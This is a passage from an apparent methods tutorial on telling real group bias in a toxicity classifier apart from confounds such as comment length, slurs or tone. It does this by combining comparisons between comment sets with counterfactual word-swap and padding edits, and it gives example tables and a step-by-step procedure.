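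| The swap raised some scores and lowered others. | Plot the individual differences. | There are large changes in both directions. |
| The classifier reacts to the group's name only in wording typical of transphobic attacks. | Replace "trans" with "gay" in the transphobic comments. | Their scores rise. |
| The homophobic comments contain more slurs. | Replace the slurs in both sets with neutral names for the groups. | Most of the gap disappears. |
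| The classifier doesn't recognise common transphobic claims. | Add equally long transphobic and homophobic claims, without slurs, to the same neutral comments. | The homophobic claims raise scores more. |
| The sets differ in length. | Compare comments of similar length, then pad and trim them. | The gap shrinks, and padding changes the scores. |
| The transphobic set contains milder comments. | Have people rate hostility without seeing the scores, then compare comments with equal ratings. | The gap shrinks. |

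Several of these could be true at once. Replacing "trans" with "gay" in the transphobic comments is a good first test, because the participant already had the comments and had only tried replacing "gay" with "trans".

### What do the four combinations support?

In the next table, "shift" means a difference larger than the tolerance, and "no shift" means the comparison passed an equivalence test. A result that meets neither definition is inconclusive and doesn't belong in any row.

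| Concept-level test | Instance-level test | What this supports | What this does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Shift | The two kinds of comment get different scores, and the edit also changes the score. | The edited property explains the whole difference between the sets. |
| Shift | No shift | Most of the difference comes from something the edit left alone. | The classifier treats the groups alike, or length must be the cause. |
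| No shift | Shift | The classifier reacts to the edit, but other differences between the sets offset the reaction. | The sets will also get equal scores on a forum with a different mix of comments. |
| No shift | No shift | Neither comparison produces an average shift that matters. | No individual score changes, or other edits would have no effect. |

When both tests find a shift, the user should check that the shifts go in the same direction. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained models to identify people's occupations from online biographies. They compared how often the models were right for women and for men, then swapped the gender words in each biography. For nearly every occupation, the swap produced a smaller gap than the comparison of real women and men. For a few, including DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite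 signs.

The same researchers also built an example in which a model's results differed between sets of texts even though the edit had no effect. They used a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and set the weights of all gender words to zero. Swapping those words then changed nothing, but the model still identified most occupations more reliably for one gender, because other words in the biographies correlate with gender. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) finds a similar pattern in explanations written by language models. Errors in the explanations didn't depend on a person's group, but certain data values triggered them, and those values were more common in some groups.

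An edit can also reveal an effect that a comparison of sets misses. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with 10,000 invented Indian personas. Editing the personas showed that caste and class had a combined effect, beyond their separate effects, in all but one model. Comparing unedited personas didn't show this, but the researchers say that comparison had too little data to detect it. Its result is therefore inconclusive and doesn't show that some other difference offset the effect.

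The two tests should also present the texts to the model in the same way. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that language models show much more gender bias when forced to choose between two options than when judging each one separately. On one benchmark, a model's preference gap was 0.77 with a forced choice and 0.06 with separate questions, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete preference). If a user asked about single comments in the concept-level test but showed both versions together in the instance-level test, that difference alone could make the results disagree.

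### A procedure for the length dispute

Settling the dispute over short anti-Semitic and long anti-Asian comments requires several tests because different causes can produce the same results on most of them. The next table shows five invented models on the forum from earlier, where 80% of the anti-Semitic comments and 20% of the anti-Asian ones are short. For the model that reacts to tone, all short comments are hostile and all long ones are calm. The last two columns give the new score minus the old one.

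| What the model reacts to | Anti-Semitic minus anti-Asian | Same, within length groups | Padding short comments | Replacing "Jewish" with "Asian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.24 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Hostile tone | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of the group | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Anti-Semitic stereotypes | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Length and name | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.40 | +0.10 |

Each model has a different combination of results, although no single column distinguishes all five. With a real classifier, the user should set the tolerance and choose the edits before looking at any scores, then take these steps:

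1. **Compare the two sets.** This shows whether there is a gap on the forum and how large it is. If the sets turn out to be equivalent, the other steps can still be worthwhile, because the effects of length and content may offset each other.

2. **Compare the sets within length groups.** This needs no new texts. If the gap disappears, length or something that goes along with it, such as tone, accounts for the gap. If it remains in narrow length groups, length alone can't be responsible.

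3. **Pad the short comments and trim the long ones.** If length itself matters, the two edits should move the scores in opposite directions. If neither edit does anything but the gap disappeared in step 2, the user should look for another property that differs between short and long comments.

4. **Swap the target word.** The user should do this in both directions and report short and long comments separately, since the name may matter only in short ones. Replacing an unrelated word in the same comments shows how much the classifier reacts to any small edit.

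5. **Check the edited texts by hand.** Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, point out that swaps based on word lists ignore grammar, context and subtle references to a group. Two people should read a random sample of the padded, trimmed and swapped comments without seeing the scores and mark any that make no sense or have changed in some other way. If they find problems, they should check the remaining texts too and repeat the calculations without the faulty ones. If they find none in a sample of 50, up to about 6% of the edited texts could still be faulty.
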